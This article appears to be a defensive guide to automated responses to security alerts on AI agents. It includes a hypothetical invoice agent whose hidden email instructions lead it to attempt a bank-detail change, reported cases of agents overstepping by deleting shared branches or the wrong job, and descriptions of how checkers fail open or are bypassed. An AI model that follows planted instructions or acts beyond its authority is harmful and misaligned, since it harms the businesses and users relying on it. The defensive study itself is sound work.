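# Automated responses to security alerts on AI agents: blocking, preserving state, resetting and escalating

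## What a security alert on an agent is, and what can be done about it

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop, calling tools and acting on what they return. A security alert on an agent is a report from monitoring software that something the agent has read or is doing looks suspicious. The people who run the agent decide how to respond, usually through rules they wrote beforehand. The options are to note the alert and let the agent continue, withhold a document, block an action, ask a person, save a copy of the agent's state, erase that state, or shut the agent down. Each option limits some harms but has drawbacks when the alert is false.

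### The agent loop and an invoice case

At each step of the loop, the software gives the model its *context*, which is all the text the model has to work from, including instructions, the conversation so far, documents and the results of earlier steps. The model responds with text or with a *tool call*, which is a request for the software to do something, such as send an email or run a command. The software carries out the request, adds the result to the context and starts the next step. Many agents also have a *memory*, which is information they store outside the context and can read in later sessions. The cybersecurity agencies of the United States and four allied countries also count permissions as part of an agent, according to the law firm Reed Smith's summary of their guidance. An agent's permissions limit how much damage a bad step can do.

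Everything reaches the model as text, whoever wrote it. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), a paper on detection techniques, treats tool results as a third channel into the model, alongside the operator's instructions and the user's messages, and one that an adversary can control. In a *prompt injection*, an attacker uses that channel by planting instructions in material the agent will read, hoping the agent will follow them.

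A hypothetical company uses an agent to handle supplier invoices. At step 22 of a session, the agent opens an email that contains hidden instructions. A detector that scans incoming text raises a weak alert, but under the company's rules alerts of that strength are only logged, so the agent keeps working. It writes a note to memory at step 30 and emails a supplier at step 35. At step 41, 19 steps after opening the email with the hidden instructions, it tries to change the bank details the company holds for a supplier, and a second detector, which checks tool calls, raises an alert. By then, the note is stored where next week's session will read it, one message has left the company, and nobody yet knows which of these steps the hidden instructions influenced.

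### Where a detector can sit

A detector is a rule, classifier or model used to judge whether something is suspicious. It can monitor what the agent reads, what the agent does, or the whole session.

*Beyond Pattern Matching* describes a gate on what the agent reads. The gate intercepts each raw tool result before it joins the context, runs several kinds of classifier over it, and then blocks it, passes it on with a flag, or "sanitises" it by quoting it in a way that marks it as data. This can catch an attack before the agent acts on it; at step 22, the invoice agent had done nothing wrong yet. But the gate has to be quick, because a few extra seconds on every tool call would make an interactive agent unusable. It also classifies text without information about how the agent will respond. *DriftNet* (2026) cites figures from one test suite in which a GPT-4 agent, now an old model, followed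 the injected instructions in only about a quarter of cases. So an alert can correctly identify an attack in an email even though the attack would have failed. Alerts can also be false. *AgentSys* (2026) lists harmless third-party requests among the things such detectors mistake for attacks, and suppliers do sometimes write to say that their bank details have changed.

A detector on the action side examines each tool call before it runs. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one for the company's coding agent, in which a second model replaces the human who would otherwise approve commands. That model receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the tool results so that planted text has no direct way to reach the checker, and removes the agent's own prose so that the agent can't persuade the checker to approve a call. As a result, if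 the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never named it, nothing in the checker's input shows whether the agent looked the number up or invented it. File reads and edits inside the project folder skip the check because engineers judged them low in risk. A similar checker at step 41 would compare a change of bank details with a request to process invoices and find no authority for it, though it might well have allowed the note at step 30.

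Products often combine the two positions. Auto mode also scans tool results and adds a warning to the agent's context when one looks like an injection. *MAS-Guard* (2026) intercepts user inputs, tool registrations, tool calls, tool results and the agent's replies, with separate detectors for planted instructions and for actions that the user's request doesn't support. Some evidence that layering works comes from a test that Anthropic commissioned from the firm Trajectory Labs, reported by the software developer Simon Willison. The firm tried 72 injection scenarios on coding agents, and none of 720 attempts succeeded against three current Claude models in auto mode. The result doesn't show how much the models contributed and how much the detectors did, and Willison was cautious about the larger claim behind it, writing that he "would love to believe" it.

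Some attacks look harmless at every step. A note, an email and a record update are all normal for an invoice agent, and only the sequence is odd. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) points to benchmarks that score whole sessions because some risks emerge across steps and appear in no single message. *DriftNet*, a detector of this sort, works from the log alone and labels every step, marking where an injection entered and which later steps it took over. In its own evaluation, it recovered the exact entry points in 98.7% of attacked sessions and raised false alarms on 2.9% of the harmless sessions chosen to be difficult. Those numbers come from a research protocol, and it may perform worse on a live stream of invoices. Its output is still what an investigator at step 41 would want, because it connects the blocked bank change to an email nineteen steps earlier and labels the note and the message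 in between.

### Holding the action, or running alongside it

A detector's position determines what it can examine, but whether the agent waits for the verdict is a separate choice. OpenAI's *Guardrails*, part of the documentation for its agent-building toolkit, describes two settings for checks on user input. By default, the check runs in parallel with the agent, which saves time, but the agent may already have run tools when the check triggers. In the other setting, the agent starts only after the input passes the check. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* recommends the second setting when the cost or risk of starting the agent is too high.

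If the check at step 41 holds the tool call, the alert means the change was only attempted, and the old bank details are still in place. If the check runs alongside the call, the same alert may arrive after the payment system has accepted the change, and the company then has to undo it.

The absence of an alert doesn't always mean that a check ran. In OpenAI's toolkit, input checks run only for the first agent in a chain and output checks only for the last. Tool checks cover functions that developers define themselves, but they don't run on hosted tools or on some built-in tools, including the shell. In OpenAI's separate guardrails library, a check that fails to execute returns "not triggered" by default, and the work continues. The documentation calls this "Fail-Safe Mode", though most engineers would say that it *fails open*, meaning that it allows the action when the check is unavailable.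 A strict setting raises an error instead, which lets the developer *fail closed*, refusing the action until a check has run. For cybersecurity work, OpenAI advises failing closed if a review times out.

### Two causes behind the same alert

An agent may try to change bank details because an attacker told it to, or because it was trying to be helpful. The second case is *overreach*, an action beyond what the user or operator authorised, with no attacker involved. In *AI Incident Management*, written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Raunak and Cihon (2026) similarly distinguish attacks on AI systems, such as prompt injection, from harm caused by misuse or malfunction.

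Anthropic's incident log includes examples of overreach. When a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", it began deleting branches on the shared server. When another said "cancel my job", the agent tried to delete the job with the closest matching name on the cluster. Anthropic distinguishes four possibilities: eager overstepping, honest mistakes about what an action will affect, injection, and a model pursuing goals of its own. It says it doesn't currently see the last of these in practice. Its first defence in all four cases is to block the action.

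What the company should do after the block depends on what caused the action. If the cause was an injection in an email, the company can take the email out of the agent's context, delete the note from step 30 if it derives from the email, look for the same email in other inboxes and let the agent resume with a fair chance of behaving properly. Suppose instead that the email was harmless and the agent had found an old account number on a scanned invoice and decided to "correct" the record. There is no hostile text to remove, and if the company restarts the agent with a clean context, the same model will get the same instructions and invoice and may well make the same correction. A clearer instruction, a narrower permission or a question to the user would help here.

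Some detectors help more than others in telling an injection from an agent overreaching on its own. An alert on content identifies a particular text, which an alert on an action usually doesn't. A checker like Anthropic's can't identify one, because its designers kept the tool results from it. The weak alert from step 22 therefore becomes more useful when read with the one from step 41, because together they make injection the likelier explanation. They don't prove it, since an agent can ignore a planted instruction and later overreach on its own. Labeling an action as injected also has official consequences. Practices that NIST and two other US agencies published in October 2026 treat an injected action as "instructed". According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, this means the action isn't treated as the primary cause of what the agencies call a control incident.

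### The available responses

An operator can combine the following responses, and their costs differ a good deal.

| Response | What it prevents | What it leaves untouched | What it destroys | Can the operator reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Log**: record the alert and continue | Nothing directly; it helps later investigation | The suspect text and every pending action | Nothing | Nothing to reverse |
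| **Warn**: add a notice to the agent's context | Harm that the agent avoids by heeding the notice | The suspect text, the tools and the permissions | Nothing, though a false warning can put the agent off good information | Partly: the notice can go, but steps taken because of it remain |
| **Block input**: keep a text out of the context | Influence from that text by that route | Copies the agent has already read; overreach | Nothing if the operator keeps the original; the agent works without it meanwhile | Yes, by releasing the text |
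| **Block action**: refuse a tool call | That one call | The cause, and other routes to the same result | No data; if the alert is false, the work that depended on the call | Yes, by allowing the call later, unless a deadline has passed |
| **Wait for a person**: hold the action until someone decides | The action, until approval | The context and memory; a mistaken approval | Time | Yes, until the person approves and the action runs |
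| **Snapshot**: save a copy of the agent's state as evidence | Loss of evidence | The running agent and all its effects | Nothing, but it creates another copy of confidential data | Yes, by deleting the copy |
| **Reset**: remove context or memory, or return to an earlier saved state | Further influence from whatever the reset removes | Effects outside the agent, its permissions, the original source | Work in progress, and evidence if nobody saved it | Only with a saved copy |
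| **Stop**: end the agent's run | Further steps by that agent | Completed actions, stored memory, live credentials, other agents | Unsaved state, and the service while it is down | Usually by restarting, though lost state stays lost |

In the invoice case, the third column matters most. Blocking the bank change leaves the email in the context and the note in memory. A reset that clears only the context leaves the note, as does stopping the agent, which may also leave a working password to the payment system. None of the eight responses recalls the message sent at step 35. How strong an alert must be to justify the more disruptive responses depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

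### What incident response already provides, and what agents change

Security teams had a procedure for alerts long before there were AI agents. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) is the current US version, the third revision of NIST's Special Publication 800-61. When the 2012 edition was published, incidents were fairly rare and a team usually dealt with one in a day or two. Incidents are now frequent, and recovery often takes weeks or months. The new edition therefore makes incident response part of an organisation's overall risk management, and groups the incident work itself under three functions: Detect, Respond and Recover.

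*Detect* covers monitoring and analysis. An event is any observable occurrence in a computer system. Analysts declare an incident only when the evidence meets preset criteria, taking known false positives into account. By that standard, the alert at step 41 is a reason to investigate whether an incident has occurred.

*Respond* includes containment, which stops an incident from spreading, and eradication, which removes whatever would let it continue. Nelson and colleagues suggest that organisations consider automating some containment, such as halting an infected program, while also letting staff choose actions by hand. They ask responders to preserve the integrity and origin of the evidence. They also note that every strategy has trade-offs. For example, watching an attacker for longer yields more evidence, but it delays the return to normal work and gives the attacker time to get further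 in.

*Recover* means restoring systems and confirming that they work. Under the guidance, responders check backups for signs of compromise before using them. This advice applies almost unchanged to an agent's saved states. A state saved at step 28 of the invoice session already contains the email, so restoring it would reload the attack.

Other parts carry over less well. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that participants in a May 2026 NIST workshop on AI incidents, attended by more than 400 people, warned that automated attacks and agent failures may unfold faster than human responders can react. Participants also doubted that isolating one machine would contain an agent, because agents work through many tools and connected services, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. Another machine with the same credentials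 could reach the invoice agent's mail account and payment system just as easily.

Agents also don't always behave the same way. *When the Playbook Breaks* (Meghnagi, Ciccarelli and colleagues, 2026), a guide by consultants at Deloitte Italy, notes that a malicious prompt may succeed in one session and fail in the next. An investigator who reruns the invoice session and sees no attempt on the bank details has therefore learned little. The guide recommends reconstructing what happened from records instead of trying to reproduce it.

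Those records are mostly text. In ordinary network monitoring, a manipulated chatbot revealing someone's data looks like any other successful request. Meghnagi and colleagues want organisations to keep, at a minimum, the prompts, the outputs, the tool calls, the queries to document stores and the identity behind each interaction. They admit that this is difficult, because prompts are full of personal and confidential data, and a log that the organisation can't lawfully keep is no use to an investigator. A reset also erases the agent's context and memory, which are part of this evidence.

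NIST has begun to consider how much of its guidance needs rewriting. In *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, Nelson (2026) asked which example incidents, if any, would motivate new guidance. MeriTalk reports that NIST now plans an update and is considering one part for cybersecurity incidents involving AI systems and possibly a second for misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. This split would put prompt injection and overreach under different headings.

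## When an uncertain alert justifies a response

At step 22 of the invoice session, a scanner raised a weak alert on an email, and the company's software logged it and let the agent carry on. Whether that was the right response depends on how likely the alert was to be true and how much harm would come from ignoring a true alert or acting on a false one. Decision theory, the study of choice under uncertainty, gives a short rule for weighing these.

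### The rule for one response

Let p be the probability that an alert is true. Let c be the cost of responding when it is false, such as staff time and delayed invoices. Let L be the net loss that the response averts when the alert is true, which is the damage avoided minus the cost of responding. Over many alerts of the same strength, a share p of the responses save L each, and the rest waste c each. Responding therefore pays when

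p × L > (1 − p) × c,

which rearranges to

p > c / (c + L).

The right-hand side is the threshold. If c and L are equal, an alert has to be more likely true than false to justify a response. If L is 99 times c, a probability of 1% is enough. In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) derived the general version for any classifier with two possible answers. He pointed out that acting as if something were true can be rational even when it is probably false, as when a bank declines a large card payment that is most likely legitimate.

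Elkan also warned against measuring costs from different starting points. In the cost table published with one set of loan data, refusing a loan cost the bank more if the applicant would have repaid, although the bank's cash position is the same either way. An operator makes a similar mistake by counting the cost of ending a session only when the alert is false, so L has to be a net figure.

In *Toward Cost-Sensitive Modeling for Intrusion Detection and Response* (2002), Lee, Fan and colleagues divided these costs for network attacks into the damage an attack does, the cost of responding, and a penalty for disrupting legitimate work. In their terms, c is the response cost plus the penalty, and L is the damage averted minus the response cost. They scored attack types on a relative scale. Taking full control of a machine scored 100 for damage and 40 to 60 for response cost. Probing a network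 scored 2 for damage and 5 to 7 for response cost, so they would only log it.

They then compared two policies on data from a simulated military network. Responding to every predicted attack led to a total loss of between 27,105 and 28,255 points, depending on the detection model. Responding only when the damage from an attack was at least as great as the loss from responding reduced the total to between 24,646 and 25,776, close to the 24,046 expected with perfect detection. However, the second policy treats each alert as certainly true. That did little harm in a test where every model's error rate was below 0.2%, but most alerts on a working agent are likely to be false.

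### Why most alerts are false

The *base rate* is the share of all checked events that are in fact harmful. When attacks are rare, a detector examines so many harmless events that even a low error rate on them can produce more false alerts than true ones. If b is the base rate, D the share of attacks the detector catches and F the share of harmless events it wrongly flags, Bayes' theorem gives

p = bD / (bD + (1 − b)F).

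*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applied this formula to a small computer site with a million log records and two intrusions a day, each intrusion affecting ten records. If a detector caught every intrusion and wrongly flagged only 1 in 100,000 harmless records, about two-thirds of its alarms would be true. If it wrongly flagged 1 in 1,000, about 2% would be true, and Axelsson expected that nobody would pay attention to the alarms at that rate.

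Suppose that one in 10,000 of the texts the invoice agent reads contains an injection, and that the scanner catches 95% of injections and wrongly flags 1% of harmless texts. (These figures, like all the others for the invoice company, are illustrative.) Among a million texts, 100 contain injections, and the scanner flags 95 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless texts. The probability that an alert is true is therefore 95 / 10,094, or about 0.94%.

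Catching every injection would raise p only to 0.99%, whereas halving the false positives would raise it to about 1.9%. Some real checks have much higher false-positive rates than the imaginary scanner. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026), for example, reports an 11.1% false-denial rate, after case-by-case review, for its gate on agents' actions. At that rate, fewer than one in a thousand of the company's alerts would be true.

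It also matters whether the company measures false positives per text or per session. With a 1% false positive rate per step, a harmless session with 41 checked steps has about a one-in-three chance of at least one false alert, assuming the errors are independent.

### The invoice email

Suppose L is $5,000 for each response the company might choose. L has to be an average that includes attacks the agent would have ignored. For example, if the agent would carry out a $20,000 fraud one time in four, L is $5,000.

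Adding a warning to the agent's context costs $2 if the alert is false, so it is worth doing whenever p exceeds 2 / 5,002, or 0.04%. Withholding the email in response to a false alert costs $60, because someone has to find and release it, so its threshold is 1.2%. Ending the session costs $300, and its threshold is 5.7%. At a p of 0.94%, only the warning is justified. The company should have added the warning instead of just logging the alert. It was right not to withhold the email, because that would have wasted $59 on average to save $47.

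But the conclusion about withholding would reverse if one text in 7,900 contained an injection instead of one in 10,000, and few companies could tell those two rates apart. The other conclusions are less sensitive to the rate. The warning would still be justified if injections were 20 times rarer, and ending the session wouldn't be justified unless they were about six times more common.

In *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, Ulvila and Gaffney (2003) calculated the range of base rates in which an alarm should change what an operator does. They took a detector similar to one from a 1998 US military evaluation and assumed that missing an intrusion is 500 times as bad as a false alarm. If fewer than about one session in 15 million is an intrusion, the operator should ignore every alarm. If more than 0.7% are, the operator should treat every session as an intrusion, even without an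 alarm. For withholding emails at the invoice company, the equivalent range is from one injection in 7,900 texts to about one in five.

### A second alert

Suppose the company runs a second, independent check on the same email before the agent reads it. This check catches 80% of injections and wrongly flags 0.4% of harmless texts.

The alerts are easiest to combine as odds, the chance that an alert is true divided by the chance that it is false. An independent alert multiplies the odds by its *likelihood ratio*, D / F. The odds start at 1 to 9,999. The scanner's ratio of 95 raises them to about 1 to 105. The cross-check's ratio of 200 then raises them to 1.9 to 1, or a p of about 66%, so all three responses now pass.

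| Response (illustrative figures) | Cost if the alert is false | Threshold for p | Scanner alert alone (0.94%) | Both alerts (66%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warn the agent | $2 | 0.04% | Pays | Pays |
| Withhold the email | $60 | 1.2% | Doesn't pay | Pays |
| End the session | $300 | 5.7% | Doesn't pay | Pays |

If the cross-check raises no alert, p falls to about 0.2%, and the warning is still the only response that pays.

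Ulvila and Gaffney found that two independent detectors of the same quality cut the expected cost to less than a third of what one achieved, at the base rate of the 1998 evaluation (43 intrusions in 660,000 sessions). Adding a clearly worse detector to the first still cut it nearly in half. When intrusions were very rare, the best policy was to respond only if both detectors raised alarms, but an alarm from either was enough when intrusions were more common.

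These gains depend on the detectors making independent errors, but detectors that read the same text often make the same mistakes. A genuine letter from a supplier about new bank details might well set off both of the company's checks. Suppose the cross-check wrongly flags 30% of the harmless texts that the scanner has already flagged, instead of 0.4%. The cross-check's likelihood ratio then falls from 200 to less than 3, and the two alerts together give a p of only 2.5%, which still justifies withholding the email but not ending the session. To find the right ratio, the company has to test the cross-check on the scanner's false alerts, because the cross-check's error rate on ordinary emails would be misleading.

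### Responses that avert only part of the loss

The calculations so far assume that each response averts the whole $5,000 loss. This overstates the benefit of a warning, which leaves the email where the agent can read it. But a warning costs only $2, so even one that doesn't work well can be worth using. After the scanner's alert alone, it is worth the cost if it averts more than about $210 of the $5,000 on average.

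Partial effectiveness matters more when the company compares responses. Suppose the warning averts $1,500, withholding the email averts $4,000 and ending the session averts $5,000. At a p of 10%, ending the session passes its own test, but withholding the email is the better choice, because it does most of the good at a fifth of the cost. To decide whether to move up to a more disruptive response, the company should apply the threshold formula to the differences:

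p > extra cost / (extra cost + extra loss averted).

Moving from withholding to ending the session costs an extra $240 and averts an extra $1,000, so it pays only above 19%.

The later a response begins, the less loss it can prevent. Lee and colleagues include a term for damage already done when the response begins. At step 41 of the invoice session, that term would cover any harm from the message sent at step 35.

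### Scores that are not probabilities

Many detectors produce a score between 0 and 1, but that score may not be a good estimate of p in live traffic, because it can depend on the proportion of attacks in the training set. If half the training examples were attacks, a score of 0.9 may mean a 90% chance of an attack in that set and a much lower chance in live traffic. Elkan gives a formula for converting a probability from one base rate to another. If one in 10,000 live texts contains an injection, that 90% becomes about 0.09%. The formula assumes that the proportion of attacks has changed but the kinds of attacks and harmless texts have not.

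Counts from tests need the same caution. *Structurally Close, Temporally Distant* (2026) compares two gates that block agents' actions. At one setting, the gate that tracks influence between steps blocked 48 more attack actions and 15 more harmless ones than the gate that tracks only the order of steps. If live traffic had the same mix of attacks and harmless actions as the test, the extra blocks would be worthwhile unless a false block did more than 3.2 times as much harm as a missed attack. Where attacks are much rarer, the extra blocks could easily stop more harmless actions than attacks.

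*Influence Is Not Authority* (2026) examines guardrails that measure how strongly outside material influenced an agent's action. Unauthorised actions scored as more attack-like overall, but across 24 matched cases, the score moved further on average when the researchers changed only the source of a required value and the action remained authorised. This harmless change reversed the decision in at least 14 of the 24 cases with one scoring model and at least 15 with another. A threshold high enough to clear the harmless actions missed most of the unauthorised ones. An invoice agent has to take account numbers from invoices, so such a guardrail would have trouble with the agent's ordinary work, however carefully the company estimated c and L.

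When a score ranks cases correctly but exaggerates their certainty, Elkan advises finding the best cut-off by experiment. The invoice company would sample past alerts at each score, have people investigate them, and use the share that turned out to be true. With p below 1%, it would need thousands of investigated alerts for a useful estimate.

### Very large losses and changing attack rates

An estimate of the average loss, L, can miss a rare disaster. Suppose that one true injection in 1,000 would cost the company $10 million. This adds $10,000 to L and lowers the threshold for withholding the email from 1.2% to 0.4%, so the scanner's alert alone is enough to justify withholding it. If the disaster happens once in 10,000 injections instead, the threshold is 0.99%, and the same alert isn't enough. A company that has never suffered such a loss has little basis for choosing between the two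 estimates.

Expected cost may not be the right guide for every company. Ulvila and Gaffney argue that replacing their single cost figures with ranges of possible costs would give similar results, because the method uses only the expected cost. That is reasonable for a company that can absorb its losses and let them average out over the years. But if a $10 million loss would bankrupt a company, it has reason to spend more than the expected cost of that loss to avoid it, perhaps by requiring approval for every large payment, whether or not there is an alert.

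The base rate can change too, because attackers decide how often to attack. *A Framework for the Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems* (Cárdenas, Baras and Seamon, 2006) treats the choice of threshold as a game against an opponent who can shift the attack rate and the detector's error rates within limits that the defender estimates. The defender picks the setting whose worst case is least bad.

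One test of this used old log data and a simple detector that flagged programs running with unusually long inputs. The setting that looked best in a two-week evaluation had an expected loss of 0.028 per program run, counting a false alarm as 100 and a missed attack as 850. In three other weeks its loss was 0.069, even though attacks were rarer, because it missed more attacks and some ordinary programs had long inputs. The setting chosen for the worst case had a loss of 0.027 in those weeks. The comparison covers one data set with known flaws, but it shows that a setting can do much worse when conditions differ from those of the evaluation.

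At the invoice company, a burst of malicious emails might raise the base rate to one in 100. The same scanner alert would then be correct 49% of the time, and all three responses would be justified. The company could notice the burst because the share of texts raising alerts would roughly double. It couldn't be sure of the cause, since someone could also send harmless text that sets off the scanner.

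### Asking a person

The company can ask an employee to look at the email before letting it through or withholding it. In pattern recognition this is called the *reject option*, and Chow's 1970 analysis is the classic treatment. A classifier makes no decision when it is too uncertain, which carries a smaller penalty than an error. For a security alert, this gives two thresholds. The software allows the event below the lower threshold, blocks it above the upper one, and refers it to an employee in between.

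*Act or Escalate?* (2026) derives a confidence threshold below which an agent that uses a language model should escalate to a person. If the person's review costs c₁ and a wrong action costs c₂, the agent should escalate whenever its confidence in its own answer is below 1 − c₁/c₂. For example, if a wrong action costs ten times as much as a review, the agent should escalate if it is less than 90% confident. The paper also proves that the expected cost rises with the size of any systematic bias in the agent's confidence, whether the agent is overconfident or underconfident.

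That formula gives both kinds of error the same price and assumes that escalation settles the matter. For the invoice company, missing an injection costs far more than delaying a harmless email, and the reviewer can be wrong. Let r be the cost of a review, m the chance that the reviewer approves a real attack, and f the chance that the reviewer rejects something harmless. Comparing the average costs of allowing, asking and blocking shows that asking is cheapest when p lies between

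(r + fc) / ((1 − m)L + fc)

and

((1 − f)c − r) / ((1 − f)c + mL).

Suppose a review costs $10. If the reviewer never makes a mistake, the company should ask the reviewer whether to withhold an email whenever p is between 0.2% and 83%. If the reviewer approves 20% of attacks and rejects 5% of harmless emails, the range shrinks to between 0.3% and 4.4%. Most of the change is at the upper end because, above 4.4%, withholding the email without a review is better than relying on a reviewer who misses one attack in five.

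With the scanner's alert alone, p is 0.94%, which is inside even the narrower range. Letting the email through then costs $47 on average, withholding it costs $59, and asking for a review costs about $22. With both alerts, p is well above the range, and the company should withhold the email without waiting for a review. When the response costs as little as the $2 warning, a $10 review always costs more than it saves.

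The reviewer's error rate may rise above 20%, however, because this reviewer would see more than 100 false alerts for each real injection. Axelsson cites studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and ships as evidence that people lose faith in an alarm when half of its alerts are false, and here 99% are. Asking would still be better than letting the email through as long as the reviewer missed fewer than about 72% of attacks, but a reviewer who approves everything out of habit would miss all of them.

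In *Uncertainty-Aware, Risk-Adaptive Access Control for Agentic Systems using an LLM-Judged TBAC Model* (2025), a language model scores the risk of an agent's request and estimates its own uncertainty, and the request goes to a security officer if either number exceeds a configurable limit. The rule has no upper threshold for risk, so even a request that is almost certainly dangerous waits for the officer. It also doesn't account for the officer's time, so the people who set the limits would have to.

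### Alerts that accumulate over a session

If the company doesn't end the session at step 22, it can still end it at a later step. Waiting brings more evidence, but a real attack may do damage in the meantime. Mathematicians call this type of problem *optimal stopping*.

Suppose the cross-check runs some steps after the scanner's alert, by which time 30% of any loss has already happened. Ending the session immediately would cost $297 on average, and never ending it would cost $47. Waiting, and ending the session only if the cross-check also raises an alert, would cost about $22. At a p of 66%, it is better to act immediately, because ending the session costs $103 on average, while waiting for another independent check of the same quality costs about $1,440. Acting and waiting cost the same at a p of about 12%, so the prospect of more evidence raises the threshold for ending the session immediately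 from 5.7% to about 12%.

Hammar and Stadler (2021), in *Intrusion Prevention through Optimal Stopping*, developed this idea for computer networks. Their defender can't see the attacker and maintains a *belief*, the probability that an intrusion is under way given everything observed so far. At each step, the defender allows for the chance that an intrusion has just begun and updates the belief with the latest alerts and login attempts. The defender has a fixed number of actions to take in a set order. One is revoking users' certificates, and the last is blocking all outside access, which stops the service along with any intrusion.

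Hammar and Stadler show that an optimal policy is to act when the estimated probability of an intrusion reaches a threshold, which can depend on how many actions remain. Computing the exact thresholds is infeasible for most real networks, so they learn approximate ones by trial and error in a simulation that uses statistics from a working replica of the network.

An agent operator could use the same structure, with issuing a warning, withholding a document and ending the session as the ordered actions. It would be difficult to measure how often each kind of alert appears in attacked sessions and in normal ones, which the method requires. The method also assumes that the attacker starts at a random time and follows a fixed sequence of steps, but a person who writes injections for a particular company's agent may do neither.

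*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes simpler waiting-time policies for cases where so few users are attackers that acting on every signal is too expensive, but ignoring every signal makes the detector useless. For agents, *ClawSentry* (2026) describes a monitor that counts recent high-risk events in a session and looks for bursts of activity, such as ten calls to one tool within five seconds. If an agent uses a highly dangerous tool on a password or a system file, the monitor immediately gives the action its top risk rating, whatever the count. Skipping the count makes sense when L is very large.

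A count is easier to set up than a belief, but it discards information. In ClawSentry's benchmark settings, high-risk events drop out of the count after 300 seconds, though operators can change this limit. If the invoice agent took six minutes to get from step 22 to step 41, an alert on the email would no longer count when the agent tried to change the bank details. A belief would still reflect that alert, and would fall only as far as the uneventful steps in between suggested that nothing was wrong.

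## Blocking what the agent reads

Withholding the invoice email at step 22 would have kept both the hidden instructions and the invoice from the agent. Less drastically, the company could delete only the suspect passage, let the agent read the whole email with a warning, or give the email to a second model that has no tools. The choice determines how much useful text the agent still receives if the alert is false and what an attacker can still do if it is real.

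### Four treatments of a suspicious input

Software can block an entire suspicious email by storing the original where the agent can't read it and giving the agent a notice instead. The notice should state that a security check withheld an email, because an agent that receives an empty result may report, for example, that no invoice arrived. The user needs to know the sender, the time and the reason, and needs a way to release the email. Some software goes further and ends the conversation. When one of Anthropic's classifiers interrupts a response, the application receives a stop reason of "refusal". Sample code in Anthropic's documentation then empties the conversation history, so the user loses the whole conversation even if the alert was false.

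Removing a passage requires a detector that can locate it. Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2025), in *CommandSans*, trained a small model to label each token (a word or part of a word) according to whether it belongs to an instruction addressed to an AI system. The labelled tokens are deleted and the rest are passed on. In one training example, an email asks John to send in his application and make a payment, and tells his email assistant to forward his bank statements. Only the request to the assistant is labelled. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, instead give the text and the user's task to a second language model, which returns a cleaned version. Knowing the task helps that model judge what belongs, but a model that can follow instructions may follow the planted ones. Das and colleagues chose a model that can't follow instructions for this reason.

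The operator should mark where text was deleted, so that the agent knows something is missing, and keep the original for the user. Removing instructions aimed at the agent also leaves in place requests addressed to people. If a fraudster's email asks the accounts department to "please pay into our new account", that request stays in the email, and the invoice agent may act on it.

A warning leaves the text intact. The software marks where the text begins and ends and tells the agent that it comes from outside and may contain instructions the user never gave. Some systems mark all outside text this way, a technique known as *spotlighting*, while others, including Claude Code's auto mode, add a warning only after an alert. The alert is logged, and the user can carry on undisturbed unless the agent changes its plan because of the warning.

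The remaining treatment keeps the raw text away from any model that can act. The main agent asks for specific facts, such as the invoice number, amount and due date. A second model without tools reads the email and answers, and ordinary software checks that the amount is a number and the due date is a date before passing them on. The main agent is told that the answers come from an untrusted document, and the user can see both the answers and the original. An injection can still produce a wrong amount, but it can't trigger a tool call. This protection weakens if the second model can return free text, because a summary can repeat the planted instructions to the main agent.

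Willison calls this separation the *Dual LLM* pattern. CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, extends it by having software outside the model decide which proposed actions may run. McKerchar writes in *Inside the lethal trifecta*, a guide from the security firm Sophos, that no mainstream agent software has adopted either. A company that wants this separation would have to build much of it itself.

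### What filtering costs in completed tasks

Much of the evidence comes from AgentDojo, a benchmark released in 2024 in which an agent carries out 97 tasks such as managing email, using online banking and booking travel. Researchers first run the tasks without attacks to see how many the agent completes, then plant injections in the tool results. The detector that came with the benchmark reduced the success rate of attacks on GPT-4o from 57.7% to 8.0%, but it also reduced the share of tasks completed without an attack from 83.0% to 41.5%. Researchers have since tried newer detectors and alternatives to rejection. The table adds results from Das and colleagues, and from a test on 32 AgentDojo tasks in *CT0* (2026), a paper on models for cybersecurity.

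| Test | Defence | Tasks completed without attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhagwatkar and colleagues, GPT-4o | None | 83.0% | 57.7% |
| | Spotlighting | 71.7% | 41.7% |
| | Removal by a language model | 74.1% | 0.0% |
| | CaMeL (published figures) | 53.6% | 0.0% |
| Das and colleagues, GPT-4o | None | 69.1% | 34.7% |
| | Detector that blocks the agent | 7.2% | 0.0% |
| | Removal by token labels | 77.3% | 3.5% |
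| *CT0* | None | 23 of 32 | 16 of 64 |
| | System-1 guard | 13 of 32 | 4 of 64 |
| | System-2 guard | 22 of 32 | 2 of 64 |

The figures can be compared only within one test, because the two undefended GPT-4o agents differ by 14 percentage points in completed tasks and 23 in successful attacks. Some of the defences changed the results by less than that.

In the test by Das and colleagues, the blocking detector stopped every attack, but even without any attacks the agent completed only 7 of the 97 tasks, compared with 67 when it had no defence. Each alert stopped the agent, so a single false alert made the task fail. With a defence that deleted suspect text instead, the agent completed 75 tasks, though the gain over 67 may just be variation between runs. A mistaken deletion removes some words from a document, and the agent can often finish without them.

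The same detector interfered far less with ordinary tasks on Agent Security Bench, a benchmark covering ten fields including finance and e-commerce. There it reduced a Claude model's completion rate without attacks only from 93% to 90%. On BIPIA, which plants instructions in various kinds of document, it cut successful attacks in emails from 68.5% to 6.5% but did nothing against attacks in articles the model had to summarise. A company therefore can't use a published false-positive rate to predict how much a detector will interfere with an agent's work on the company's own invoices.

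A more cautious guard isn't necessarily more secure, either. In the *CT0* test, the System-2 guard let through fewer attacks than the System-1 guard, and the agent lost one harmless task instead of ten. A third guard, a fixed list of text patterns, stopped all 64 attacks, but the agent finished only 18 of the 64 tasks under attack, compared with 42 without a guard.

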